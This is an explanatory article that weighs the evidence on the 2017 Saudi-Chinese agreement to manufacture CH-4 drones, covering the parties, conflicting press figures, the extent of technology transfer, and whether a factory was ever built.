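# The 2017 agreement to produce Chinese CH-4 drones in Saudi Arabia

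## What was signed in 2017 and what was disclosed

On 16 March 2017, during King Salman's state visit to Beijing, the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC) signed a partnership agreement with the King Abdulaziz City for Science and Technology (KACST) to manufacture drones in Saudi Arabia. Newspapers and defence magazines soon described the agreement as a plan for a factory making the CH-4, a Chinese drone that can carry missiles. Neither party has published the text, so public knowledge of the agreement comes from a very short announcement, a Saudi executive's remarks on Twitter about what may be a related agreement, and press reports of uneven quality.

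### The parties and the aircraft

CASC is a Chinese state-owned group. Its main military products are missiles, space systems and drones, according to *Wings Along the BRI* (Alden, Krol and colleagues, 2020). One of its subsidiaries, the China Academy of Aerospace Aerodynamics in Beijing, began work on the CH (Caihong, "Rainbow") drones in 2000, according to GlobalSecurity's *Chang Hong-4 (CH-4) Rainbow-4*. Another CASC company, Aerospace Long-March International Trade (ALIT), sells the group's products abroad.

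KACST is the Saudi state's research body for science and technology. Its president in 2017 was Prince Turki bin Saud bin Muhammed. During the same visit, he also signed a memorandum on Saudi participation in China's Chang'e-4 moon mission, according to Saudi Gazette's *King's China visit nets agreements worth $65b* (2017). The other Saudi party, Taqnia, is a technology investment company owned by the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Its subsidiary Taqnia Aeronautics handled the drone business.

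The CH-4 is a remotely piloted, propeller-driven aircraft with a wingspan of 18 metres, built to stay in the air for a day or more. It weighs about 1,300 kg at take-off and carries up to 345 kg. CASC makes the CH-4A for reconnaissance and the CH-4B, which carries weapons as well as sensors. A crew of two flies the aircraft from a ground control station. *China improves Rainbow UAV capabilities* describes the station as fixed or mobile, with an encrypted radio link that needs a clear line of sight to the aircraft. This type of link reaches roughly 150 km, and a satellite link extends control beyond 1,000 km.

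Published weights for the CH-4 differ a little, with one outlier. A 2014 company brochure cited by GlobalSecurity gave a maximum take-off weight of 1,260 kg and a payload of only 115 kg. *Saudi Arabia*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, lists a loaded weight of 4,500 kg, which is almost certainly a mistake. That would make the CH-4 heavier than the Wing Loong II, a larger Chinese drone that RUSI lists at 4,200 kg with a bigger payload, and much heavier than CASC's own larger model, the CH-5, which the company's 2016 promotional material listed at 2,600 kg.

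### The two agreements

The earlier agreement is less well documented. Ali Mohammed al-Ghamdi, the chief executive of Taqnia Aeronautics, wrote on Twitter that there was a signed agreement with ALIT to manufacture CH-family drones in Saudi Arabia. Janes' *Saudi Arabia to build Chinese UAVs* reported the remark but gave no date or place for the signing. South China Morning Post's *Chinese drone factory in Saudi Arabia first in Middle East* cites "a Chinese military website and military experts" as saying that Taqnia and ALIT signed a protocol for a drone production line in February 2017 at IDEX, a biennial arms fair in Abu Dhabi.

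Janes calls the 2017 document an agreement, the South China Morning Post calls it a protocol, and Shephard Media's *Saudi factory to churn out Chinese UCAVs* calls it a memorandum of understanding. The difference has some practical importance because a memorandum of understanding usually doesn't commit anyone to build anything. The Saudi signatory is Taqnia in one account, its aeronautics subsidiary in another, and "a Saudi public investment fund" in Shephard's.

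There is firmer evidence for the second document, a partnership agreement covering the manufacture of drones. KACST announced on 16 March 2017 that its president and the chairman of CASC had signed it. The official Saudi Press Agency listed it among the documents signed in front of King Salman and President Xi Jinping. The Peninsula's *Saudi Arabia, China Sign Cooperation Agreements* (2017) relays that list, which describes the document only as "a partnership agreement for manufacturing drones", without naming a company, model or weapon.

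Israel Defense's *Behind the Chinese Drone Factory in Saudi Arabia* dates both agreements to 2016. This is a mistake, since the same article lists the drone partnership among the deals from the king's visit of 15 to 18 March 2017.

The connection between the two documents is less certain than most accounts suggest. Janes reported both without linking them. Quwa's *Saudi Arabia will license-produce Chinese armed drones* called the relation unclear but judged a link plausible because Taqnia and KACST had worked together on other technology projects. Shephard Media stated that the March agreement "firms up" the earlier one with ALIT. This is a reasonable inference, because ALIT is CASC's own sales company and both documents concern making drones in the kingdom, but neither KACST's announcement nor al-Ghamdi's remarks, as Janes reported them, mention the other agreement.

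### How a drone partnership became a CH-4 factory

Janes explicitly noted that KACST gave no details beyond the fact of the agreement. An Indonesian military blog reposted the Janes report, and the repost's wording looks reliable because it matches a separate paraphrase, iHLS's *Chinese UAVs to Be Built in Saudi Arabia*, on every relevant point.

Al-Ghamdi gave somewhat more detail about the agreement with ALIT, saying that the drones would belong to the CH family, that they would serve both military and civilian purposes, and that their makers would market them to other countries in the region. Applying these details to the KACST agreement assumes that the two agreements are connected.

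Press reports then added that the drones would be built in a Saudi factory and that the model would be the CH-4. The South China Morning Post, citing Janes, wrote that KACST had "confirmed" that the Middle East would get its first factory for Chinese "hunter-killer" drones, but the Janes report contains no such confirmation. Janes mentions the CH-4 as a type already in Saudi service, and the South China Morning Post names it only to explain what CASC makes. By 28 March, Defense News (2017) was describing the Saudi plant as CASC's third CH-4 factory outside China, after Pakistan and Myanmar, and as a possible hub for servicing the CH-4s of Egypt, Iraq and Jordan.

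The CH-4 was the obvious candidate because it was CASC's main export drone and the Saudis already flew it, but other readings were possible. Shephard Media wrote of "a variety of armed and unarmed UAVs". AIN's *Saudi Arabia Buying and Building Chinese Armed Drones* (2017) reported a plant for the CH series and said it was not clear whether the agreement covered only the CH-4 or the CH-5 as well. Three months later, the Wall Street Journal's *Unable to Buy U.S. Military Drones, Allies Place Orders With China* (Page and Sonne, 2017) reported that Chinese and Saudi officials had agreed in March to jointly produce as many as 100 Rainbow drones, including the CH-5. This is the best-sourced statement of the agreement's scale, but it gives only an upper limit and is attributed to unnamed "people involved".

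DSIAC, a US defence information centre, reported that the plant would make CH-4Bs and also assemble the Wing Loong II. This version is more doubtful, because Chengdu Aircraft Industry Group, which makes the Wing Loong, is part of the state aviation group AVIC and competes with CASC in armed drones. It would have been odd for a CASC partnership to assemble a rival's aircraft, and the other accounts of the signing do not mention it.

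The parties never published a price, a quantity, a site or a timetable. Nor did they say what share of the parts Saudi firms would make, or whether the kingdom could export the finished aircraft without Beijing's approval. Al-Ghamdi spoke of regional marketing, which implies some right to sell abroad, but he did not say who would approve a sale. AIN named Qatar as a possible customer in April 2017, two months before Saudi Arabia cut relations with Qatar.

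### The $65 billion

In the absence of a price for the drone facility, some accounts cited $65 billion, a figure that covers the king's whole visit. Defense News called the facility part of "a $65 billion deal", but there was no single deal of that size. *Saudi Arabia and China Are Eyeing Deals* (Toh, 2017), drawing on Reuters, reported that the king had overseen the signing of deals "worth potentially $65 billion". The figure came from China's deputy foreign minister, Zhang Ming, who was estimating the potential worth of memorandums of understanding and letters of intent on everything from energy to space, as quoted in the Saudi Gazette.

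The reported numbers of documents can be reconciled. The Saudi Press Agency's list, as given by The Peninsula, has fourteen entries, and the drone agreement is fifth. Wang (2017), in *Saudi king's China trip nets agreements 'worth billions'*, also counted fourteen memoranda, about which officials gave no specifics. The Saudi Gazette reported another 21 deals between companies, which brings the total to 35, the same as in Defense Mirror's *China Saudi Arabia To Co develop Drones*.

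Several of the company deals concerned oil refining and petrochemicals. Saudi Aramco was to look into refining and chemical projects in China with the state firm Norinco, and the Saudi chemicals company SABIC agreed to develop petrochemical projects with Sinopec. Such projects can run to billions of dollars each. Nobody put a value on the drone agreement, and it can't be worked out from the $65 billion.

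### The figure of 300 aircraft

According to many later accounts, Saudi Arabia was to build 300 CH-4s, but that figure originally referred to the purchase of a different aircraft from a different manufacturer.

At the end of February 2017, China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that a foreign buyer had placed the largest overseas order yet for a Chinese military drone, the Wing Loong II. Hürriyet Daily News' *China says it has received its largest foreign drone order* noted that Xinhua did not name the buyer or give the size of the order. Trade outlets supplied both details. Army Recognition's *China defense industry will deliver 300 Wing Loong II* (2017) announced 300 aircraft for Saudi Arabia and cited no source. On 22 March, Al Defaiya's *Saudi Arabia Orders 300 Chinese Combat UAVs* (2017) reported a signed contract for 300. Defence Blog ran nearly the same text but gave the number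 as 30. A zero was added or dropped between these two versions, and neither gives a source that would show which number is right.

The Diplomat's *What's Behind China's Big New Drone Deal?* (2017) put the order at either 30 or 300 Wing Loong IIs and treated the CH-4 production line separately. In April, AIN cited Saudi media reports of 300 Chinese drones worth about $10 billion and took them to be Wing Loong IIs.

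Quwa suggested that the record order might have gone to CASC, because CASC had the manufacturing agreement. The original Xinhua report makes this unlikely, because its source was the Chengdu institute that designed the Wing Loong II, and the institute had no reason to announce a competitor's sale.

Over the following years, accounts of a purchase became accounts of production. RUSI described a licence from the Chengdu group for up to 300 Wing Loongs, and potentially CH-5s too. Warrior Maven's *Chinese drones are going to war all over the Middle East* reports a $10 billion deal to manufacture as many as 300 Wing Loong IIs in the kingdom. Weapons Reputation's *CASC CH-4B UAV*, an entry in a database of arms used in Yemen, mentions "some 300 UAVs" and the CH-4 assembly line in one sentence, but as separate things. In *Vision 2030*, Mitzer and Oliemans (2022) describe reports that combine the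 two into a production line that would make some 300 CH-4Bs over a decade. They were wary of the story, and wrote that it was unknown whether such an agreement was ever signed or even planned. Their doubt is fully justified for the 300 CH-4Bs, but too broad if it extends to the partnership itself, which KACST announced.

A figure of 300 is hard to believe for any Chinese drone of the period. CSIS's *Drone Transfers Data*, which draws on the arms-transfer database of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists 181 Chinese drones exported worldwide between 2008 and 2018, of which 19.3 percent, or about 35, went to Saudi Arabia. CASC's own sales figures, which Macau Daily Times printed in 2018, show just over 30 CH-4s sold to all foreign customers since 2014, for more than $700 million. A run of 300 for one country would have been about ten times as many aircraft. The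 SIPRI-based table in Alden and colleagues lists the Wing Loong II order behind the story as 50 aircraft for Saudi Arabia in 2017, which matches neither 30 nor 300.

### The CH-4s Saudi Arabia already had

US export limits had kept Saudi Arabia from buying American armed drones, and it was flying Chinese ones before it signed any agreement to produce them. In February 2017, at a ceremony for its new F-15SA fighters, it confirmed that it was flying them. In a photograph from the event, Janes identified what looked like a more advanced CH-4 than the one Iraq had shown, with a bulge on the nose large enough for a satellite antenna. It stood beside what appeared to be AR-1 laser-guided missiles and FT-9 guided bombs.

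Sources disagree on how many CH-4s Saudi Arabia had. RUSI reports two, bought in 2014, and adds that they may be the unarmed A version. Alden and colleagues report five ordered in 2014, and Weapons Reputation reports five delivered in 2015. Both rely on SIPRI's data, so they are not independent counts. RUSI also cites SIPRI, along with the campaign group Drone Wars UK, but does not explain its lower number.

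Five is the slightly better-supported figure. RUSI's entry has other faults besides the weight. It lists a Saudi purchase of five Wing Loong IIs in 2014, but that aircraft first flew in February 2017, and the table in Alden and colleagues lists fifteen of the older Wing Loong I for 2014. RUSI's suggestion that the CH-4s were unarmed also fits poorly with the weapons in the photograph, although displaying weapons at a ceremony does not prove that the aircraft could fire them.

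Better numbers are hard to find because neither seller nor buyer discloses them. Page and Sonne found that the Chinese government and the manufacturers would not name their customers, and that Saudi officials declined to comment. Outsiders therefore count drones in satellite images, but an image of a Saudi runway does not show whose aircraft are on it. The United Arab Emirates flew CH-4s over Yemen alongside the Saudi ones. A news report reposted by SDQuébec describes an image from early 2018 of Chinese armed drones next to American-made surveillance drones at an airfield in southern Saudi Arabia. RUSI could not establish whether a CH-4 filmed crashing in Yemen in August 2018 was Saudi or Emirati.

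## How much technology was to be transferred

The partnership between CASC and KACST could have given Saudi Arabia anything from a repair shop to the ability to build armed drones by itself. The terms are undisclosed, so writers have inferred the extent of the transfer from the wording of the 2017 reports and from CASC's supposed factories in Pakistan and Myanmar. KACST added to the confusion by unveiling its own armed drone eight weeks after the signing.

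### Manufacture or assembly

In the more ambitious reading, the kingdom was to get licensed production, with Saudi plants making an agreed share of a Chinese design and learning to build aircraft as they did so. The best argument for this reading is that KACST and Taqnia Aeronautics had both spoken of manufacture, according to Janes, and the South China Morning Post wrote of a "drone production line". Antony Wong Dong, a military observer in Macau, told the newspaper that Beijing had probably offered the drone project as a substitute for the DF-21D ballistic missile, which Saudi Arabia had tried to buy in 2014. That may also have given China a political reason to be generous, but Wong was explaining why it would offer a project at all and did not discuss how much know-how came with it.

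In the more modest reading, Saudi workers would assemble Chinese kits and repair the region's CH-4s, while CASC kept the design and the key parts. Shephard Media wrote that the agreement would allow drones "to be assembled in the kingdom". StrategyPage's *China Moves Production To The War Zone* (2017) described an "assembly plant" that would also handle repairs, major maintenance and upgrades. The account of Zhou Chenming, who had worked for CASC's drone subsidiary, also supports this reading. He told the South China Morning Post that the factory would also assemble associated equipment, which would improve after-sales service for Middle Eastern clients, and he called the project "small business" compared with the other deals made during the king's visit.

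The terms used for the project don't establish how much technology was to be transferred. AIN called the same facility a "manufacturing plant" and an "assembly line" within two paragraphs. Taqnia Aeronautics also used "manufacture" loosely. In Arab News' *Saudi combat drone makes debut* (2017), one of its directors said that the An-132, a transport aircraft it was developing with Ukraine's Antonov, was ready for manufacture. He said that the production line "begins in Ukraine and ends in the Kingdom", that the aircraft's devices were American, British, French and Canadian, and that Saudi Arabia planned to make the tyres. By that standard, assembling drones from Chinese kits would also count as manufacturing.

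### From servicing to design authority

An armed drone consists of an airframe, an engine, a sensor turret (a swivelling ball that holds the cameras and targeting laser), a satellite link, flight software and munitions. A recipient can learn to handle some of these without the others. The table sets out four levels of transfer, ending with design authority, which is both the knowledge and the right to change the aircraft.

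| Level | What the recipient can do alone | What it must still buy | Reported for this deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing | Inspect aircraft, swap worn parts, fit upgrades from the maker | Complete aircraft, spare parts, munitions, software updates | Yes: StrategyPage, Defense News, Zhou |
| Kit assembly | Join, wire and test aircraft | Airframe sections, engine, turret, satellite link, flight software, munitions | Yes: Shephard Media, StrategyPage |
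| Local airframe manufacture | Build wings, fuselage and tail from the maker's drawings; repair heavy damage | Engine, turret, satellite link, flight software, munitions | Only if "manufacture" means more than assembly |
| Design authority | Alter the airframe and software, add new sensors or weapons, design a successor | Whatever local industry can't make, often engines and electronic parts | No |

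Much of the CH-4's usefulness comes from equipment other than its airframe. StrategyPage describes two upgrades that China announced in 2016. One let crews control the aircraft and fire its laser-guided missiles by satellite. The other was a new sensor turret with an infrared camera that could identify targets up to 20 km away. A Saudi plant could install that turret without learning how to make it, and even if the plant built every wing and fuselage, it would still depend on CASC for the equipment that finds and hits targets.

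Kit assembly leaves the recipient most exposed to supply cutoffs, because production stops when kits stop arriving. Myanmar's military planned to produce the DART-450, an Austrian-designed aircraft, but a lack of parts halted the work, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Burma's Quest for Drone Supremacy*.

Licensed production usually starts with kits and moves towards making the airframe locally. The local share of the work is the most informative number in such a contract, but nobody published it for the CASC agreement. Even a published share can mislead. GAMI, the Saudi regulator of defence manufacturing, relayed the company's estimate of 60 percent local work and components for the later Saudi project to build the Turkish Karayel-SU drone. Mitzer and Oliemans report, however, that the Turkish firm supplies the critical components.

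Even developers that design their own drones can depend on imported parts. Pakistan's state weapons developer, NESCOM, designs drones and builds its own sensor turrets, but it still imports engines for its larger drones. According to Quwa, the country's industry also can't supply the advanced lenses and microcontrollers that its subsystems need.

Saudi Arabia later sought some of the missing technology. In March 2022 the Saudi electronics company ACES signed an agreement with China Electronics Technology Group, another state-owned group, to make drone payload systems (the sensors and other equipment that a drone carries) in the kingdom. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi-Chinese pact to build drone factory in Kingdom* (2022) overstated this as an agreement to build drones. The kingdom would have needed the agreement less if CASC had already taught Saudi firms to make the CH-4's turret. Munitions took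 even longer. Army Recognition's *Saudi Arabia Fields New Indigenous Karayel Armed Drone System* (2026) reports that a locally produced guided weapon was displayed on the Turkish-designed Karayel drone in February 2026.

### The factories in Pakistan and Myanmar

The claim that CASC had already set up CH-4 factories in Pakistan and Myanmar came from Zhou, though Defense News printed it without naming a source. Those factories, if they existed, would be the best guide to what CASC meant to do in Saudi Arabia, but the evidence for them is poor in both countries.

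Pakistan did produce an armed drone of probable Chinese origin, the Burraq, but it resembles the smaller CH-3. Pakistan described the Burraq as locally made when it announced the drone's first strike in September 2015. The head of its air force, Sohail Aman, insisted that Pakistani engineers had developed the technology independently, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan Air Force denies China helped military acquire armed drones* (2015). But Neil Gibson of Jane's studied the published images and found that the Burraq "strongly resembles" the CH-3. Pieter Wezeman of SIPRI argued that the aircraft had to be Chinese or based on Chinese technology because, although a simple reconnaissance drone needs only basic technology, "integrating weapons is a different level". Bhai and Mitzer (2022) state that Pakistan acquired a licence to produce the CH-3A.

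A licence is the most plausible explanation, though the resemblance alone does not prove it. In any case, the CH-3 is a different aircraft from the CH-4. StrategyPage gives its weight as 640 kg, about half the CH-4's, and its endurance as 12 hours.

Pakistan later bought finished CH-4s. Quwa traces the first sign of a purchase to 2016, when CASC's lead drone designer said the company was talking to a South Asian customer. According to Shephard Media's *Pakistan is confirmed as CH-4 UAV importer*, trade records show that five aircraft supplied by ALIT arrived in January 2021. The article describes them as Chinese-built. If Pakistan had had a working CH-4 factory in 2017, it would have had little reason to import finished aircraft four years later. Zhou, or the reporter who paraphrased him, probably used "CH-4 factory" loosely to include production of the Burraq.

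The Burraq is nevertheless the best precedent for reading the Saudi deal as an ambitious transfer of technology. Bhai and Mitzer report that the Pakistani company GIDS drew on the Burraq's design to create an improved drone, the Shahpar-1. If the licence existed, Pakistan used it to go from building a Chinese drone to designing its own.

The evidence for a CH-4 factory in Myanmar is weaker. CSIS's *Tatmadaw Deploys Chinese-Made UAVs* asserts that CASC operates one there but gives no source, and in the next sentence calls it unclear whether Myanmar had obtained any CH-4s. The only Chinese armed drones it documents there are 12 CH-3As, which SIPRI lists as procured in 2014 and 2015.

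Researchers at the University of Texas, writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, searched satellite images, photographs and leaked material for a drone industry in Myanmar. They found early prototypes that resembled simple remote-controlled planes, and a design called the Yellow Cat, which various accounts describe as a copy of the CH-3 or of another Chinese model, the Sky-02. They found no photograph or video of a CH-4 in Myanmar's service. A pro-junta outlet reported CH-4s in combat in April 2024, but Radio Free Asia's *Myanmar military adds advanced Chinese drones to arsenal* (2024), which relays the story, describes the drones as "Chinese-built". A hidden assembly shop remains possible, but a plant producing CH-4s for years should have left more evidence than this.

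### KACST's own drone

On 11 May 2017, soon after the CASC agreement, KACST unveiled the Saqr-1 ("Falcon", also spelled Saker-1), a long-endurance drone that could carry weapons. *Saudi Arabia Launches New Drone Program* (Shay, 2017) discussed the drone and the agreement together, and some accounts treat the CH-4 as the main influence on the Saqr-1's design. The aircraft are close in size. Quwa's *Saudi Arabia unveils Saqr 1 armed drone* gives the Saqr-1 a maximum take-off weight of 1,400 kg, against about 1,300 kg for the CH-4. It also reports that the Saqr-1 could use the Chinese AR-1 missile and FT-9 bomb. *Saudi Arabia Reveals Saqr 1 UAV* (Bisaccio, 2017) quotes Jeremy Binnie of Jane's, who saw "what look like Chinese weapons" in KACST's pictures.

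The Saqr-1 can't have come from the March agreement, because nobody could design, build and fly an aircraft of this size in eight weeks. The director of KACST's drone project dated its start to 2000, and KACST had built 38 of the smaller Saqr models by August 2014, according to Arab News' *First stage of Saudi drone factory complete* (2017). The article also names the Saqr-1, and not the CH-4, as a product of KACST's Riyadh factory.

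Mitzer and Oliemans trace the Saqr-1's design to the Bateleur, a drone by the South African company Denel Dynamics, but do not describe how the design reached Riyadh. They also write that the Saqr-1 was developed with UAVOS, a US-based company, since at least 2012, and this connection is better documented. Host reports in *UAVOS, KACST unveil Saker-1B autonomous-capable MALE UAV* that a later version, the Saker-1B, came out of a ten-year joint effort to develop a flight-control system. GPS World's *UAVOS and King Abdulaziz City collaborate on flight control system* describes the same partnership and 1,000 hours of take-off and landing tests. Much of a drone's design knowledge lies in its flight-control system, and this one has a known origin outside China.

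The Chinese weapons are evidence of some technical help from China, but not of design transfer. To fire an AR-1, a drone needs a launch rail and wiring that fit the missile, software to arm and release it, and a laser to mark the target. For this, KACST would have needed Chinese technical data or Chinese engineers to do the work, but not the drawings of the CH-4's wing or the source code of its autopilot. Saudi Arabia also seems to have already had both weapons for its CH-4s, so those in the pictures may have come from existing stock.

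KACST's president, Prince Turki, said in Arab News' *King Abdulaziz City for Science and Technology unveils strategic drone program* (2017) that the Saqr-1 was "designed and manufactured by Saudi hands", but also that rocket, sensor and laser technologies had come from several international companies, which he did not name. He said the drone's weapons had a range of up to 10 km and an error of less than 1.5 metres, the same figures as those published for the AR-1.

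A similar shape is even weaker evidence of technology transfer. Long-endurance drones tend to look alike because long, slender wings save fuel. The CH-4 closely resembles the American Predator, but that does not show that the Predator's maker gave CASC its drawings. Matching parts, tooling or software would be much better evidence, but no source reports any for the Saqr-1 and the CH-4.

The test results of KACST's drone also fit poorly with a transferred CH-4 design. In November 2017 KACST advertised a payload of up to 400 kg and an average altitude of 25,000 feet. Two years later, the manager of its aeronautics centre told Arab News (*Saudi technology city developing drones*, 2019) that the drone had carried up to 150 kg, reached 15,000 feet, and fired a missile and a bomb. If KACST had been working from CASC's drawings, its drone should have come closer to the CH-4's payload of 345 kg.

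### What Saudi Arabia wanted and could demand

*How Saudi Arabia Bent China to Its Technoscientific Ambitions* (Al-Sudairi, Hai and Alahmad, 2023), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the fullest account of the Saudi side. It argues that Saudi priorities steer the kingdom's technology cooperation with China. Saudi planners had worried since the 1990s about the gap between the technology the country used and what it could adapt or produce itself. Under Vision 2030, its 2016 economic programme, the government wanted at least half of military spending to stay in the country. Saudi money also funds much of these partnerships, which lets the kingdom press for local production and training.

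The study briefly covers the CASC deal, saying that KACST wanted drones more capable than its own Saqr series and "moved to set up manufacturing facilities" for the CH-4 with help from Taqnia. Its only source for the facilities is the Defense News article of March 2017, so it adds no independent evidence that CASC agreed to licensed production or that anyone built a plant.

Al-Sudairi and colleagues also examined twenty joint Saudi-Chinese technology projects from 2007 to 2021, in fields from 5G to drones, and found that 95 percent had some research and development component. This gives some support to the ambitious reading, but they classified the projects by key terms in development plans, project outlines and strategy reports. The result therefore reflects the partners' stated intentions, not what Saudi engineers learned.

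Saudi bargaining power was also limited. The kingdom had money and could play CASC off against the maker of the Wing Loong, but American armed drones were not an easy alternative, and both Chinese firms answered to the same government. Even with a generous contract, Saudi Arabia would have needed people who could absorb the knowledge. Al-Sudairi and colleagues describe a shortage of skilled labour and few personal links with China, since most Saudi scientists trained in the West. KACST's aeronautics centre had about 120 Saudi engineers in 2019, and they were still working on the Saqr.

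Kit assembly with a repair centre is therefore the more likely starting point, with local airframe manufacture as a Saudi aim for later. If KACST wanted the CH-4 because the Saqr fell short, assembling kits would also have given it a better drone years before a Saudi plant could manufacture one.

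## Whether the factory was built

No known photograph, delivery record or official statement shows a CH-4 built in Saudi Arabia. Published accounts range from saying that a factory is already operating to saying that the agreement may never have existed. Most writers who report a factory rely on the 2017 announcements rather than later events.

### The conflicting accounts

The most definite claim comes from RUSI, whose country page mentions Wing Loongs and CH-4s "which are now being produced by Saudi Arabia". The page is undated, but its latest source is an interview from November 2018. RUSI cites no source for the production claim and makes it in passing, while discussing whether Chinese drones can exchange data with the kingdom's Western aircraft. The claim is probably careless drafting, since elsewhere on the page RUSI describes only "ambitious plans" and considers what would change if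 Saudi Arabia carried them out.

Oliver, in *Middle East UCAV capabilities building up*, wrote that China was opening a production facility with KACST that would make the CH-4B and assemble the Wing Loong II. The article is undated but refers to the Saqr-1's unveiling "last May", so it probably appeared within a year of May 2017. DSIAC reported the same pairing, which is unlikely because the two aircraft come from competing manufacturers. The two accounts probably share a source, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

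Weapons Reputation quotes AIN on a CH-4 assembly line "to be established in-country" and dates the quote 17 November 2019. The wording is probably older, because it names Qatar as a possible customer, as AIN's April 2017 article did, and Saudi Arabia had since broken off relations with Qatar. The quote is therefore weak evidence that the assembly line was still planned but not yet built more than two years after the signing.

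In September 2022, Mitzer and Oliemans wrote on their site Oryx that the plan did not appear to have been carried out. They also doubted that anyone had signed a deal, but that doubt concerned the larger scheme for 300 CH-4Bs and a regional maintenance centre, so it does not conflict with KACST's announcement. Their remark about the lack of results holds whether or not a deal was signed. It carries some weight because they follow armed drones closely, though they did not describe any search for a plant.

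Helou, writing for Defense News in March 2022, said only that CASC had signed a partnership to build a facility. Xie went further in late 2022, writing in *Is the US row with Saudi Arabia driving Riyadh into the arms* that Saudi Arabia could produce the Chinese drones, but cited only the 2017 agreement. In March 2026, Defence Security Asia's *China–Saudi $5 Billion Wing Loong-3 Drone Factory Deal Signals Major Shift* listed the CH-4 among the kingdom's co-production arrangements without giving a site, a date or a source.

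In July 2023, Janes called the kingdom's CH-4Bs "Chinese-made" and described the Karayel and the Saqr as "domestically developed". The Karayel is a Turkish design, so Janes was applying the domestic label generously, but it still did not apply it to the CH-4.

### The Riyadh drone factory

The best evidence that any plant existed is an Arab News report of 17 June 2017, three months after the signing. KACST had announced that the first stage of a drone factory in Riyadh was almost complete. Khaled Al-Hussan, the KACST official who oversaw the Saudi drone project, said the factory would make drones for military and civil purposes, scientific research, urban planning and security. Taqnia Aeronautics was to market the drones and assess demand.

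The Chinese agreements involved the same two Saudi bodies and, in Taqnia's case, the same mix of military and civilian uses, so a reader who knew of the March signing could easily have mistaken the Riyadh factory for the promised CH-4 plant.

But the report does not mention CASC, the CH-4 or China. The only product it names for the factory is the Saqr-1, KACST's own drone, and the other aircraft it describes are the smaller Saqr-2, Saqr-3 and Saqr-4. Also, if the first stage was almost complete by mid-June, KACST had probably planned the building, and perhaps started it, before it signed with CASC.

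KACST could still have brought the CH-4 into the same building later. Arab News called the Saqr-1 "one of the drones" that the factory would make, so the CH-4 could have been another. The Saqr-1's structure is carbon and glass fibre, and composites make up 80 percent of the CH-4's airframe, according to Weapons Reputation. Workers who could mould and repair the Saqr-1 would therefore have had some of the skills needed for the CH-4, and assembling Chinese kits would have needed less equipment than moulding the parts. However, no account of the factory describes KACST adding the CH-4.

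It is unclear whether the factory made even the Saqr-1 in quantity. Mitzer and Oliemans reported in 2022 that no version of it had entered service and that the Saqr-2 and Saqr-4 had not reached production either. The 38 smaller drones that KACST had already built may have been prototypes or trial aircraft. The June 2017 report therefore supports only the conclusion that KACST had nearly finished part of a drone factory and intended to build its own design there.

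### The search for later traces

Searches for a later CH-4 plant in Saudi Arabia find no record of an opening ceremony, first flight, delivery or serial number. Nobody appears to have published a search of satellite images for such a plant, and one would be hard to begin because neither party disclosed a site.

SIPRI's arms-transfer database covers licences to produce weapons as well as sales of finished ones, so a Saudi production line might appear there. The extract in Weapons Reputation shows the five imported CH-4s and no licence. A later South China Morning Post article, from 2022, also draws on SIPRI and lists five CH-4Bs and more than 30 Wing Loongs. That total is close to the roughly 35 Chinese drones that CSIS data imply for Saudi Arabia up to 2018, so few, if any, CH-4s are likely to have come from a local line in those years. Both SIPRI extracts are second-hand, so they don't rule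 out a licence entry in the full database.

Saudi Arabia had reportedly lost more than twelve CH-4s by July 2022, over twice the number that SIPRI recorded as delivered. Either SIPRI missed some aircraft or some of the wrecks belonged to the United Arab Emirates. A Saudi factory could have supplied any extra aircraft, but unreported imports are a simpler explanation, given how little the seller and the buyer disclose. Mitzer and Oliemans write that the kingdom bought Wing Loongs and CH-4Bs from China in "significant numbers".

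CASC meanwhile opened and publicised a new CH-4 plant in China. Wong reports in *CASC expands domestic UAV testing and production capabilities* that its drone subsidiary opened an automated factory in Taizhou, Zhejiang province, on 30 December 2019. The first CH-4 assembled there had flown 95 km in 48 minutes on 23 October. On opening day, the company handed over its first batch, equipped for surveying and mapping, to the province's natural resources department. The plant can reportedly assemble up to 200 drones a year.

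At that rate Taizhou could build as many CH-4s in two months as CASC said it had sold abroad between 2014 and 2018. CASC therefore did not need a Saudi line to meet foreign demand, so any reason for one had to be political or commercial. CASC published the Taizhou factory's opening date, first flight, customer and output. The lack of a similar announcement from Riyadh suggests that the Saudi factory was not built but does not prove it, because it was easier to be open about survey aircraft for a Chinese civil agency than about armed drones for a country at war in Yemen.

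### The comparison with al-Duwadimi

Saudi Arabia makes ballistic missiles with Chinese help at another weapons plant, near al-Duwadimi, west of Riyadh. Neither government announced this, but outside researchers established it.

Jeffrey Lewis and other researchers identified the site in satellite images in late 2018 and made their findings public in January 2019. The images showed buildings for making rocket motors and a stand for testing them. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Suggests Saudi Arabia Is Building Ballistic Missile Factory* cautioned that it was unclear whether the plant could yet produce missiles. The researchers kept watching the site, and Lewis (2021) recounts in *Saudi Arabia Producing Ballistic Missiles* that a colleague noticed signs during 2021 that production was about to start, which were unambiguous by November. The team then took the images to a CNN reporter, who found three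 sources to describe a classified US assessment that Saudi Arabia was making missiles with China's help.

Satellite images can show that a plant exists and is active, but they rarely show who supplied the designs or trained the staff. The officials' accounts established the Chinese role. For the CH-4, no site has been identified, and no official, named or unnamed, has described a working plant.

The researchers' later work shows how specific such evidence can be. *Saudi Arabia Expands Missile Production at al-Duwadimi* (Lair, 2026) follows two new buildings from ground clearing in April 2025 to near completion in September 2026. One contains pits 5 to 6 metres on each side and has heavy walls outside to deflect a blast. Workers make a solid-fuel missile motor by pouring propellant into a casing standing in such a pit, so the pit's size limits the missile's width. Lair is fairly confident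 that the building with the pits is for casting motors and less sure that the other is for storage. Landay (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Saudi missile plant expansion may produce more powerful missiles, study says*, that the new plant might make missiles with a longer range or a heavier payload.

Drone assembly would be much harder to recognise from above than missile production. It needs no casting pits or blast walls, and a hangar where workers join wings to fuselages looks like any other hangar. Specialists also had more reason to spend years looking for ballistic missiles than for drones. The lack of satellite evidence is therefore weaker evidence against a CH-4 plant than it would be against a missile plant.

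Finished drones are easier to see, however, because they fly from known airfields, crash where people film them, and appear at arms fairs. Saudi Arabia promotes its own defense industry at the World Defense Show in Riyadh, where a locally built CH-4 would have been an obvious exhibit. An account of the 2024 show by the Stimson Center, a US think tank, describes several products labelled "Saudi Made", many of them foreign technology assembled locally. It discusses the Turkish-designed drones at some length but does not mention the CH-4.

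### What Saudi Arabia pursued next

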